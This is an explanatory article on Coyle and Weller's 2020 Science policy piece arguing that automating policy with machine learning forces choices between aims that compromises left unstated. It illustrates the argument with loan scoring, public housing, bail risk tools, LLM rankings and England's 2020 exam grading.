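# Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller's "'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges" (Science, 2020)

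## The article and the ideas it starts from

"'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges" is an article by the economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller. *Science* published it in its Policy Forum section on 26 June 2020 (volume 368, issue 6498, pages 1433–1434). It makes an argument about public policy and reports no experiment. It discusses machine learning (ML), a family of methods that use data to derive a rule for making predictions or decisions, without a person writing the rule. Critics of ML in government often call for explainability, the extent to which a system's workings or outputs can be described in terms people understand.

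According to the publisher's summary, anyone who hands a decision to an algorithm has to state what the algorithm should aim for, which can reveal trade-offs between aims that a policy had so far obscured. The demand for explanation therefore raises a political problem as well as a technical one. This account of the argument is based on that summary and on two essays in which Coyle later restated it: *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, a September 2020 commentary for the Brookings Institution, and *Socializing Data* (2022), for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

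In the Brookings essay, Coyle observes that governments often leave a policy's aim unstated because it began as a compromise between people with different goals, but an algorithm needs a clear goal to function. She thinks more explainability will never remove that difficulty. In 2022 she linked the point to "incompletely theorized agreements", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreement on a decision among people who disagree about the reasons for it.

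When the article appeared, Coyle was professor of public policy at Cambridge and co-director of its Bennett Institute for Public Policy, and Weller was a director of research in machine learning at the university. Weller's profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy also lists him as programme director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and as a board member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body set up by the British government. Their argument centres on the objective function, a term used in both their fields.

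### How a model learns to score loans

Suppose a lender wants a program that scores loan applicants. The lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, showing their income, debts, years in work and whether they repaid. In traditional programming, a programmer would write the rule by hand, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed half their income. With machine learning, engineers choose a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer searches for the numbers that make the formula fit the records best.

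"Best" needs a measure. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a paper with Weller among its authors, write the model as a function f that turns an applicant's details x into an output f(x). A loss function L(f(x), y) then measures how far the output lies from the recorded outcome y. Training is a search for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all N records as small as possible:

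minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Let 1 stand for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, and let the loss be the squared error. If the model gives a borrower who repaid a score of 0.9, the loss on that record is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If it gives a defaulter 0.6, the loss is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. The average loss is 0.185, and the computer keeps adjusting the parameters to reduce it.

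The average loss is this model's objective function, the quantity its builders set it to minimise (other systems maximise theirs). The record of repayment is its target variable, the measurable outcome the builders train it to predict. A target variable is often a stand-in for what an organisation cares about. A bank cares about profit, and a ministry that backs loans to small firms may care about keeping them in business, but the records show whether loans were repaid. A purpose affects the numbers the search returns only if someone has written it into the data, the target or the loss.

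A short decision list, with three or four conditions in order, is an interpretable model because a person can read it directly, without a separate explanation tool. A deep neural network passes the applicant's details through many layers of simple units, with each layer taking the previous one's outputs as its inputs. Even its developers may be unable to follow how income and debt combined into a score, so people call such a system a black box. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing note for the British parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, notes that the term is also used for systems whose owners conceal how they work, for example because the technology is proprietary. Publishing a secret decision list would let people read it, but almost nobody could understand a large neural network from its published parameters. Whether lenders must give up accuracy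 to get a readable model is disputed.

### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose the model turns down a café owner's loan application. People who ask for an explanation may want to know how the model works in general, why it refused her, or why the lender built it to predict repayment rather than something else. The last two questions both use "why", but Weller (2017) pointed out in *Challenges for Transparency* that the word can mean "due to what cause", looking back, or "toward what purpose", looking ahead. The cause of the refusal may be that the café's debts pushed its score below the cut-off, while the purpose is whatever the loan scheme exists to achieve.

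Researchers have built many tools for describing models and for tracing single outputs. *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, matches these tools to what people want to know. Weller was on its steering group. Someone who wants to know how a model works can use an interpretable model instead of a black box, or approximate the black box with a simpler proxy model. Another option is to split the system into stages with a readable step between them, as DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital did for retinal scans. One neural network maps the signs of disease in the scan, and a second makes a diagnosis from that map, which the doctor can inspect.

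In interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, feature importance was the most common tool for explaining a single case such as the café's. A function g(f, x) takes the model and one applicant and returns a score for each of the applicant's details. A popular version uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. It treats the details as players and divides the prediction among them as their joint winnings. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of details, so practitioners approximate it. The result can be a statement such as "55% of the decision came from the applicant's age."

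A counterfactual explanation works differently. It is the nearest altered applicant c for whom the model would decide the other way:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

where d is a measure of distance between applicants. In a loan case the answer might be that $5,000 more income would have secured the money.

All these methods start from the finished model f, and none examines the objective f was trained to optimize. Influence functions, which identify the past borrowers whose records most affected a given prediction, come closest because their formula includes the loss, but they too take the loss as given.

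The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, according to O'Shaughnessy's *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). Official notes to the rules suggest that one way to find these reasons is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. They add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can meet these requirements without explaining why its objective is to predict repayment, and few people would ask about that for an ordinary commercial loan.

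In the Brookings essay, Coyle discusses a public scheme, emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic, and asks whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Officials can agree on criteria for such a scheme without settling that question, but automating it requires a choice between saving jobs, maximising repayments, and giving each some weight. Suppose the café employs thirty people on thin margins, while a consultancy with two employees has a full order book. A model that ranks firms by likely repayment will favour the consultancy, and one that ranks them by jobs at risk will favour the café. The café's owner may receive an accurate counterfactual explanation and still object that the scheme should have aimed to save jobs.

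Answering her objection requires a justification, meaning reasons why an objective or a decision is right rather than an account of how it was produced. Coyle and Weller's article is about the demand for such justification. The Royal Society's briefing had already listed "justifiable" separately from "interpretable" and "explainable", although it applied the word to outcomes more than to objectives. Its table of explanation tools also has a column of further concerns, which includes the question of how the system's objectives are set. The briefing treats this as an additional check at another stage of the decision process, which none of the listed tools performs.

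Explanations can still help people find a bad objective or a bad target. Weller cites a classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Researchers discovered this flaw by mapping which parts of the image drove the classifier's answers. But they could call it a flaw only because everyone agreed that the task was to recognise the animal. If people had disagreed about the task, they would have seen the same map and still disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

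### Explanations in use, and transparency as a means

Weller came to the article with evidence on who receives explanations in practice. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed around twenty data scientists whose organisations did not yet use explanation tools, and around thirty people at about twenty organisations, many of which did. Most of the tools in use served the engineers who built the models, helping them look for faults. In the eight deployments the paper tabulates, the explanations were for engineers in five cases and for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the others. None were for the people subject to the decisions. The sample was small, and most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Bhatt and colleagues also found that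 organisations lacked any framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, a problem closer to the article's theme. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), a workshop paper that followed a month after the article, likewise found that explainable ML was not yet giving outsiders transparency.

In his 2017 paper, Weller is more sceptical about transparency itself. He lists eight types of transparency and distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary, since a company may explain a recommendation mainly to secure a sale. He also cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies, which is no reason at all. This suggests that an empty explanation can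 satisfy people about as well as a real one, though letting someone jump a queue is very different from being refused a loan.

Accurate information can also do harm. Weller's example is Braess's paradox, a result about road networks. Six cars must cross a network by two routes. Each route has one stretch that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and another that takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. Three cars use each route, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then all the drivers learn of a link road between the midpoints of the two routes, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car. Two cars settle on each of the three possible paths, and every trip now takes 92 minutes. All the drivers arrive later because each used the information to try to shorten their own trip.

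The example is theoretical and proves nothing about government. It supports Weller's modest conclusion, elsewhere in the paper, that transparency is sometimes a means to other goals, such as safety or fairness, and that people should not mistake it for the goal. On self-driving cars, he suggests that thorough safety tests might do more good than a complete understanding of the software. That advice assumes that people agree on the goal, as nearly everyone does about reducing road deaths. People agree less about what a loan scheme or a sentencing policy should achieve.

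### The demand for explanation in Britain, 2018–2020

When the article appeared, most official documents on AI called for explanation. O'Shaughnessy cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability. In October 2020, four months after the article, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology described several such calls in Britain. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could explain its decisions. In January 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, called explanations important for the accountability of the public sector. The same year the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, issued guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain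 AI-assisted decisions to the people affected.

Data protection law added to the pressure to explain automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force in Britain from 2018, entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in a recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding. Its provisions on automated decisions covered only those made without human involvement that had legal or similarly significant effects.

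In 2018, citizens' juries with 36 participants weighed explanation against accuracy in several uses of AI. The jurors put accuracy first for stroke diagnosis, but gave more importance to explanations for recruitment and for choosing offenders for rehabilitation programmes. The Royal Society connects this difference to how people would use an explanation, either to challenge the decision or to change their behaviour to get a better result next time.

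Nearly all of this concerned how systems work and why they produce particular outputs, though the choice of objective came up briefly. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology listed how developers optimise a system among the decisions that can introduce bias, which treats the choice as a matter of careful engineering. In 2019 the Royal Society went a little further and asked policymakers, researchers and the public to consider together how objectives are set, but it did not discuss what happens when a policy has survived because nobody set an objective for it.

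## Why an algorithm needs a stated objective when a policy may not

Coyle's two restatements support a reconstruction of Coyle and Weller's argument in four premises:

1. A machine-learning system needs a precise objective, and if it serves several aims, it needs a weight for each.
2. Democratic policies often rest on compromises that leave their aims unstated.
3. Automating such a policy therefore forces someone to choose the aims and their weights.
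4. That choice is political, and explaining how the finished model works neither makes the choice nor justifies it.

Decision theory provides one argument for premise 1. As the economist Maximilian Kasy explains in *No Data in the Void* (2019), a policymaker who wants to use data to decide whether to raise the minimum wage must first specify an objective, a set of possible actions and some assumptions about how the data relate to the world. Choosing is then a fairly straightforward mathematical problem. Data on job losses may show what a higher minimum wage would do, but they cannot supply the objective, including how much an extra dollar for a poor person should count compared with one for a rich person.

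In "Socializing Data", Coyle applies the point to areas such as justice and welfare, where she says governments often leave objectives implicit on purpose.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) explains how a policy can work without a stated aim. People in legal disputes settle cases by agreeing on a result and a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Coyle's example in the Brookings essay is that people who disagree about whether justice is for retribution or rehabilitation may still accept the same sentencing guidelines.

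Sunstein thinks such agreements make society more stable and let people with different values show each other respect. He wrote mainly about law, but his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to other parts of social life, including democratic discussion. Coyle needs that extension because most of her examples come from government departments, not courts. The lectures open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

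Officials may also leave aims unstated because weighing them is too hard. Calo (2022), in *Modeling Through*, recalls the political economist Charles Lindblom's 1959 account of how administrators "muddle through". Nobody has the information or mental capacity for the ideal approach, which is to consider every relevant value and consequence at once, so administrators pursue a specific goal and deal with side effects as they appear. Calo thinks computer models could help officials anticipate more of those effects, though he warns that the same models can obscure value judgements.

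Coyle's argument depends more on disagreement about goals than on officials' limited ability to foresee consequences. A computer that could forecast every consequence of a housing policy would greatly help an official who was muddling through, but it would not settle a dispute between two officials who wanted different outcomes.

### Two homes and four families

Coyle uses public housing as an example in the 2022 essay. She writes that policy has swung over time between giving homes to the families in greatest need and giving them to those most likely to pay the rent. The two aims conflict, but many of the same families would get homes under either.

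Some invented numbers show how this works. A council has two homes and four applicants, and it scores each family from 0 to 1 on need and on likelihood of paying. A program combines the scores using a weight w, between 0 and 1, on need:

score = w × need + (1 − w) × likelihood of paying

| Family | Need | Likelihood of paying | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5w |
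| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5w |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Family A ranks first and family D last whatever the weight, so a councillor who cares only about need and one who cares only about rent can agree to house A and turn down D without discussing what public housing is for. They will find it harder to agree on who gets the other home, because B scores higher than C only if w is more than 0.5. At exactly 0.5, B and C both score 0.55, and the program needs a rule for breaking ties.

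With more applicants, smaller differences in the weight can change who gets a home. Suppose a fifth family, E, scores 0.5 on need and 0.7 on likelihood of paying. The remaining home now goes to C if w is below one third, to E if it is between one third and about 0.57, and to B if it is higher. Two councillors who both call need "somewhat more important" might have 0.55 and 0.6 in mind, but the home would go to E under the first weight and to B under the second.

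A committee can postpone the question, choose B this month and C the next, or leave the decision to a caseworker. But a program that ranks every applicant needs a value for w before it can start. If the councillors do not pick one, whoever writes the program will, perhaps by leaving both weights equal.

The council could avoid choosing w by automating only part of the work. The program could house A, turn down D and pass the other families to a human panel. Somebody would still have to decide which aims count and how to measure them, but nobody would have to rank them. Premise 3 therefore applies most strongly to full automation. How much of the work a council could automate this way depends on how many of its applicants resemble A and D, and Coyle and Weller give no figures for that.

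In *Bridging the gap*, a review that cites Coyle and Weller's article, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out that public employment services often direct help to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. People can support this policy because they believe early help works well for this group, or because they believe the group deserves more support. But a developer building a model for the agency has to know which aim the model should serve, because predicting who will struggle most is a different task from predicting who will gain most from help.

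### Weighing one error against another

Even a system with a single prediction target needs a weight, because it can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a model estimates the risk p that a suspect will commit a serious offence if the police release them. Count a needless detention as a cost of 1 and a wrongful release as a cost of c. Releasing the suspect has an expected cost of c × p, and detaining them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Detention is the cheaper option when

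c × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + c)

If wrongly detaining a suspect is as bad as wrongly releasing one, the police should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 20% if a wrongful release is four times as bad, and to 10% if it is nine times as bad. A suspect with the same estimated risk of 15% would therefore be released if the weight is four and detained if it is nine. Better data can improve the estimate of the risk, p, but cannot determine the weight, c.

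Developers often weight all errors equally without deciding whether they should, as Annabel Manley noted in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (2020). She contrasts this with a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as granting bail to someone who then violently reoffends, than to "cautious errors", such as refusing bail to someone who would not have reoffended. The tool therefore makes around twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Manley thinks organisations should state and justify their weights, even equal ones.

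The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted arrested people by what they were likely to do in the next two years. "High risk" meant a serious offence, "moderate risk" a less serious one and "low risk" none. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested it on 14,882 custody events from 2013. She found 2.26 cautious errors for every dangerous one, compared with 1.94 in the data the developers had used to build it. These ratios depend on the weight c, but also on how many dangerous people the police arrest and how well the model can identify them, so a force could set c at ten and still see a ratio of two.

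Because of this caution, only 34% of the suspects whom HART rated high risk went on to commit a serious offence, compared with about 2% of those it rated low risk. The University of Cambridge's article *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* quotes one of the builders, Geoffrey Barnes, describing the system as 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error. Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, refers to a "deliberate over-estimation" of people's likelihood of reoffending. Both descriptions fit Urwin's figures, but they differ over which error matters more, and choosing c requires a judgement on that question.

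The errors had consequences beyond bail. HART helped custody officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme offered as an alternative to prosecution, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). Suspects had to be at moderate risk to qualify, so overestimating someone's risk could deny them the chance to avoid a criminal charge. Officers kept the final say. The force stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep the model up to date, according to Thompson's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (2022).

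HART also illustrates premise 4. Oswald and colleagues say the force could have published the model's more than 4.2 million decision points, although understanding them would have taken enormous effort. A reader who did understand them would have learned how HART reached its forecasts, but not why a dangerous error should count for more than a cautious one. Oswald and colleagues' proposed checklist for police forces has separate items for whether information is available about the model's decision rules and whether the force can justify its rates of false positives and false negatives.

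Kasy argues that any such weighting takes sides in a conflict over who gains and who loses. Coyle adds that only people can legitimately settle these conflicts. In Durham, police officers and criminologists made the choice. Even if the choice is political, that does not show whether they were the right people to make it.

### Learning the objective from past decisions

Premise 1 seems to assume that somebody has to write the objective down. Inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid this by inferring from observed behaviour which objective would explain it. In the housing example, the council choosing B over C would show that w was above 0.5, and choosing B over E would show that it was above about 0.57. With enough decisions, a program could estimate the weight closely.

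*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) applies a related idea to decisions such as which households receive welfare benefits. It first estimates how much different households gain from a programme, then works out which weights on their welfare would make the actual allocation look best. If a government helps households that gain little and passes over others that would gain a lot, the method infers that the government places more value on the welfare of the households it helped.

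Coyle accepts that inverse reinforcement learning can cope with uncertainty about the objective, but she objects that it treats the existing state of affairs as the desired one. A council's records reflect its prejudices and mistakes as well as its aims, and a weight inferred from them would carry the prejudices and mistakes into future decisions. Her housing example also suggests that if policy has swung between need and rent over the decades, a program that learned from the whole record might settle on a weight that no council ever chose.

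Incompletely theorized agreements create a problem for inference even when the records are perfect. If officials agreed on each result for different reasons, they never shared a weight, but the program will produce a number anyway. Inference therefore relaxes premise 1 but leaves the choice in premise 3. Officials no longer have to write the weight themselves, but they must still decide whether future policy should follow the pattern of past decisions.

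### Objectives written in prose

Large language models present a newer challenge to premise 1 because they follow instructions in ordinary language. An official could ask one to rank families "fairly, considering both need and ability to pay" and receive a list without choosing w. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) found that policymakers in Los Angeles would consider a related use of AI, as a tool to assist the staff who match homeless people with scarce housing.

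*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that stating goals in prose only hides how they are weighted. Its target is constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write principles in plain language and a model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when a useful answer is also dangerous. Training then produces an implicit weighting somewhere in the neural network, where nobody can read it as they could read an objective function.

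*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a more exact way to locate the problem. Its annotators, who may be people or models, use a list of principles to choose the better of two answers. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. In a conflict, the annotator must decide which principle takes priority. In the housing example, comparing A with B is a case of consensus, and comparing B with C is a case of conflict.

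Such conflicts are common. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), discussing earlier research that used these categories, reports that cases of conflict and indifference make up a large share of the data used to train models on human values. Annotators also disagreed in some cases where the principles clearly favored one answer. A developer's published principles can therefore differ from those its training enforces.

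Prose can also state a ranking openly. The longest constitution in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) has ten principles, twelve rules about which value takes priority over another, and four conditional or overriding rules. In the paper's experiments, researchers reversed one priority, such as the one between harmlessness and helpfulness, and left the surrounding rules unchanged. Anyone who writes a document like this has ranked the aims in words, as we would expect from premise 1.

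In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models with instructions that mentioned household need and limited resources but did not state how to weigh them. They gave the models pairs of homeless households from a 2022 experiment, in which 458 online participants chose which household should get long-term housing with support, while the other went to an emergency shelter. The participants' choices fell into two styles, one favouring households at higher risk of becoming homeless again and the other those at lower risk. The researchers also had models rank households using St. Louis assessments from 2021 to 2024.

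On the pairs, the models' choices broadly resembled those of the human participants. The longer rankings were much less reliable. They varied between runs and between models, and they disagreed with the official vulnerability scores the city used.

A follow-up by the same team, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, examined this inconsistency more closely. One sign of it is a circular triad, in which a model prefers household X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No fixed value of w could produce this result, because a weighted score always puts the households in a single order. The team used a coefficient of consistency:

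ζ = 1 − (circular triads found ÷ the most that could occur)

Five households can form at most five circular triads, so a model that produced two would score 0.6. The team also measured how closely rankings agreed between runs. Across data on homelessness services and hospital emergency departments, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen the most consistent between runs, with DeepSeek often in the middle. An agency's choice of model could therefore affect who gets a home in ways no official intended.

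Stronger models may well be more consistent, but Pokharel and colleagues note that their measures cannot detect bias in a judge that is perfectly consistent. A model with no circular triads and identical rankings on every run would behave as if it had a fixed weight on need that nobody had stated or approved. Officials who write the instruction in prose can get a ranking of families without ranking their own aims. A consistent model then applies a hidden ranking of those aims, while an inconsistent one may treat similar families differently for no reason.

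### Policies with agreed aims

Premise 2 covers many policies but not all. Coyle names two uses of automated prediction where people mostly want the same thing. Banks and their customers both want to prevent fraud, and doctors and patients both want an accurate diagnosis. Stating the objective in these cases is unlikely to expose a political compromise.

Even when people agree on the aim, they still have to decide how to weigh one kind of error against another. A bank that blocks more suspicious payments will stop more fraud but also inconvenience more honest customers. A hospital that lowers its threshold for suspecting cancer will catch more tumours but also send more healthy people for biopsies. Doctors and patients need a weighting too, though they may agree on one more easily than the police and the people they arrest.

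An aim that sounds uncontroversial, such as helping the unemployed find work, can also become contentious once someone makes it measurable. Kasy describes employment agencies that use algorithms to maximise the share of proposed matches that lead to a job. If an agency also penalises people who turn down an offer, he warns, it may steadily push workers into jobs for which they are overqualified, lowering their wages and eroding their skills. According to Coyle, machine-learning systems exploit the gaps in a target far more effectively than any bureaucrat.

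Government fraud detection is less straightforward than the banking example suggests. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues discuss research on the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, which has to balance raising revenue, deterring evasion and staying within its budget. It audited people on low incomes disproportionately because this was more cost-efficient, although people on high incomes misreported more of the tax they owed. The researchers found that predicting the amount of income misreported, instead of the probability of misreporting, spread audits much more equitably without an added fairness rule. Most taxpayers would probably agree that the authority should catch tax cheats, but how that task was defined helped determine which income groups it audited most.

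## Whether it helps to bring the trade-offs into the open

Officials who must choose a policy's aims before automating it can do so publicly or privately. According to the publisher's summary of Coyle and Weller's article, explainable machine learning could expose conflicting aims. Other researchers had already argued that this would improve on human decisions, whose aims can be harder to discover.

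### The case for stating aims

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, start from the difficulty of proving discrimination. An employer who turns a woman down for a sales job may lie about the reason or not know it. But whoever builds a hiring algorithm has to specify which outcome it should predict, and a court can examine that choice. If the firm says it chose punctuality because it values punctuality most, the court can check that claim against years of the firm's own appraisals and promotions.

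One algorithm, the "trainer", uses data and an objective function to produce a second, the "screener", which scores each applicant. Even when nobody can follow the screener's calculations, investigators can inspect the outcome, the data and the candidate predictors that its builders gave the trainer. They can also change one detail of an application and run the screener again, which they cannot do with a hiring manager.

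The same approach can measure a trade-off. Suppose a university wants both high first-year grades and a racially diverse class. An algorithm predicts each applicant's grades, and the university ranks Black and white applicants on separate lists. It admits enough people from each list to meet a diversity target, then calculates the average predicted grade of the class. Repeating this for other targets produces a curve showing how much of one aim, if any, the university gives up for the other, but people still have to choose a point on that curve.

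Sunstein, one of the four authors, had earlier defended incompletely theorized agreements. The two arguments can both be right, because discrimination law gives a court a standard to apply once it knows the objective, but there is no comparable standard for how much a business loan scheme should value jobs over repayments.

Kleinberg and colleagues also set the condition that organisations must store the training data and other components and make them available for examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Public agencies face a further obstacle because they often buy algorithms from companies that want to keep the details secret.

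In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) observe, like Coyle, that legislators often write vague laws because no majority could agree on anything more specific. But a vague standard, such as "the best interests of the child", can leave the hard choices to people who face less scrutiny and whose biases may then matter more. They argue that a formal model gives officials and the public something definite to dispute.

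They use subsidies for households at risk of financial hardship to show that people can share an aim and still disagree about whom to help. Suppose an agency has one subsidy and two households. Household X has a 90% chance of falling into serious debt, which the subsidy would reduce to 80%. Household Y has a 40% chance, which the subsidy would reduce to 10%. An agency that wants as few households as possible in debt should help Y, because this lowers the expected number by 0.3 instead of 0.1. An agency that wants to reduce the highest risk any household faces should help X. These figures are invented, but Abebe and her co-authors report that the two objectives can rank households in exactly the opposite order. Officials who all want to "prevent hardship" may not realise they disagree until someone has to write the objective down.

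The political theorist Josh Simons has a similar hope for public debate about algorithms, according to a 2024 review of his book *Algorithms for the People* in Boston Review. But he warns that algorithms force people to put their reasoning in technical, quantitative terms. This could exclude many of the people a policy affects. Abebe and colleagues note that values that are hard to quantify may also drop out of the model.

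### What the bail study found

In her Brookings essay, Coyle uses bail to show what algorithms might achieve and what conflicts they might expose. She writes that, according to one model, algorithmic bail decisions would cut the US prison population by 40% with the same rate of recidivism. She does not name the study, but the figure is close to one in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied pretrial release in New York. They found that detaining the highest-risk defendants first could, in principle, allow judges to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

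The result therefore applies only to people awaiting trial in one city, not to prisoners serving sentences. Coyle says about a third of US prisoners are awaiting trial. If so, and if the New York result held everywhere, the number of US prisoners would fall by about 14% (0.42 × 1/3).

Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released. A judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit, so detained defendants could be more dangerous than they appear from the records. The study addressed this by combining machine learning with a natural experiment. When strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, the behavior of those whom only the lenient judges release gives some indication of how the defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved.

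Later research also suggests that judges make avoidable mistakes. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when predicting pretrial misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

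Better prediction can ease a trade-off, for example by allowing officials to jail fewer people without increasing crime. They would still have to decide whether to use the whole gain to reduce jailing or use some of it to reduce crime.

Race complicates the choice. Coyle worries that an algorithm might recommend denying bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Kleinberg and colleagues expect Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten of the jail inmates, to benefit most. Both could be right if Coyle's concern is the make-up of the jail population. If a jail went from 1,000 inmates to 580 while the Black and Hispanic share rose from 90% to 92%, the number of Black and Hispanic inmates would still fall from 900 to about 534.

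Better prediction cannot remove every conflict between groups. Abebe and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that if groups offend at different rates, a risk score that means the same thing in each group must mislabel people more often in some groups than in others. For example, in each of two groups of 100 defendants, half of those rated high risk and a tenth of those rated low risk might go on to offend.

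| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk | Would not offend | Rated high risk but would not offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 40 | 66 | 30 (45%) |
| Group 2 | 20 | 80 | 82 | 10 (12%) |

A harmless person in group 1 is almost four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless person in the other group. The result also applies to human judges who assign risks to the two groups. This strengthens the case for bringing the trade-offs into the open, because leaving the decision to a judge would make the conflict harder to see without removing it.

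### The case for leaving aims unstated

Coyle writes in the Brookings essay, "Compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions." If a government announced that it valued repayments twice as much as jobs in its loan scheme, people who cared most about jobs would know how much they had lost and might try to renegotiate the compromise.

Coyle grants that transparency about objectives might eventually be healthy for democracy, though it would "certainly be uncomfortable". But she thinks it is naive to expect transparency to resolve conflicts in policing or welfare, where many people already distrust the authorities. In her view, governments should make their institutions trustworthy before they let machines make decisions.

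Coyle is more wary in the essay than she and Weller are in the summary of their joint article. She need not have changed her mind in the three months between them, since someone can believe both that automation will reveal a conflict and that people had good reasons to leave it alone.

Coyle's argument is weaker when the people who benefit from a compromise are not the ones who live with its results. Two parties may be glad to avoid a quarrel over child welfare, but a caseworker still has to decide whether to investigate a particular family, and the family may never learn which aim prevailed. The reviewer of Simons's book in Boston Review argues that keeping an old system is as much a political choice as adopting a new one, and warns against comparing algorithms with an idealised caseworker. Coyle also advises restoring trust first, but does not explain how a distrusted agency could do so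 without telling people what it is trying to achieve.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Coyle's most detailed example is the algorithm that graded English school students after the government cancelled exams during the pandemic. She says it failed because it lacked well-defined goals. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using the teachers' grades alone would have caused an unprecedented jump in results. At A level, the qualification most English students use to apply to university, the share of grades at A*, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%.

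Ofqual therefore chose a statistical model that predicted how many of each grade a school's students would get in each subject. The model used the school's past results, adjusted for how much better or worse that year's students had done in earlier exams than previous years' students. The teachers' rankings helped determine who received which grade. Suppose the model predicts two As, eight Bs and ten Cs for a class of 20. If the teachers recommend five students for an A, the three ranked lowest of the five get a B, however good their work was.

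Small classes provide too little data for reliable predictions. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entries, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. Coyle slightly overstates this when she says the model omitted small classes, but the effect she describes follows from Ofqual's rule. Private schools often had small classes and so avoided downgrading, while strong students at schools with poor past results were downgraded.

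Ofqual reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But a student could lose a university place by dropping a single grade. After several days of uproar, the government abandoned the calculated results. Coyle writes that everyone then received their teachers' grades, but according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

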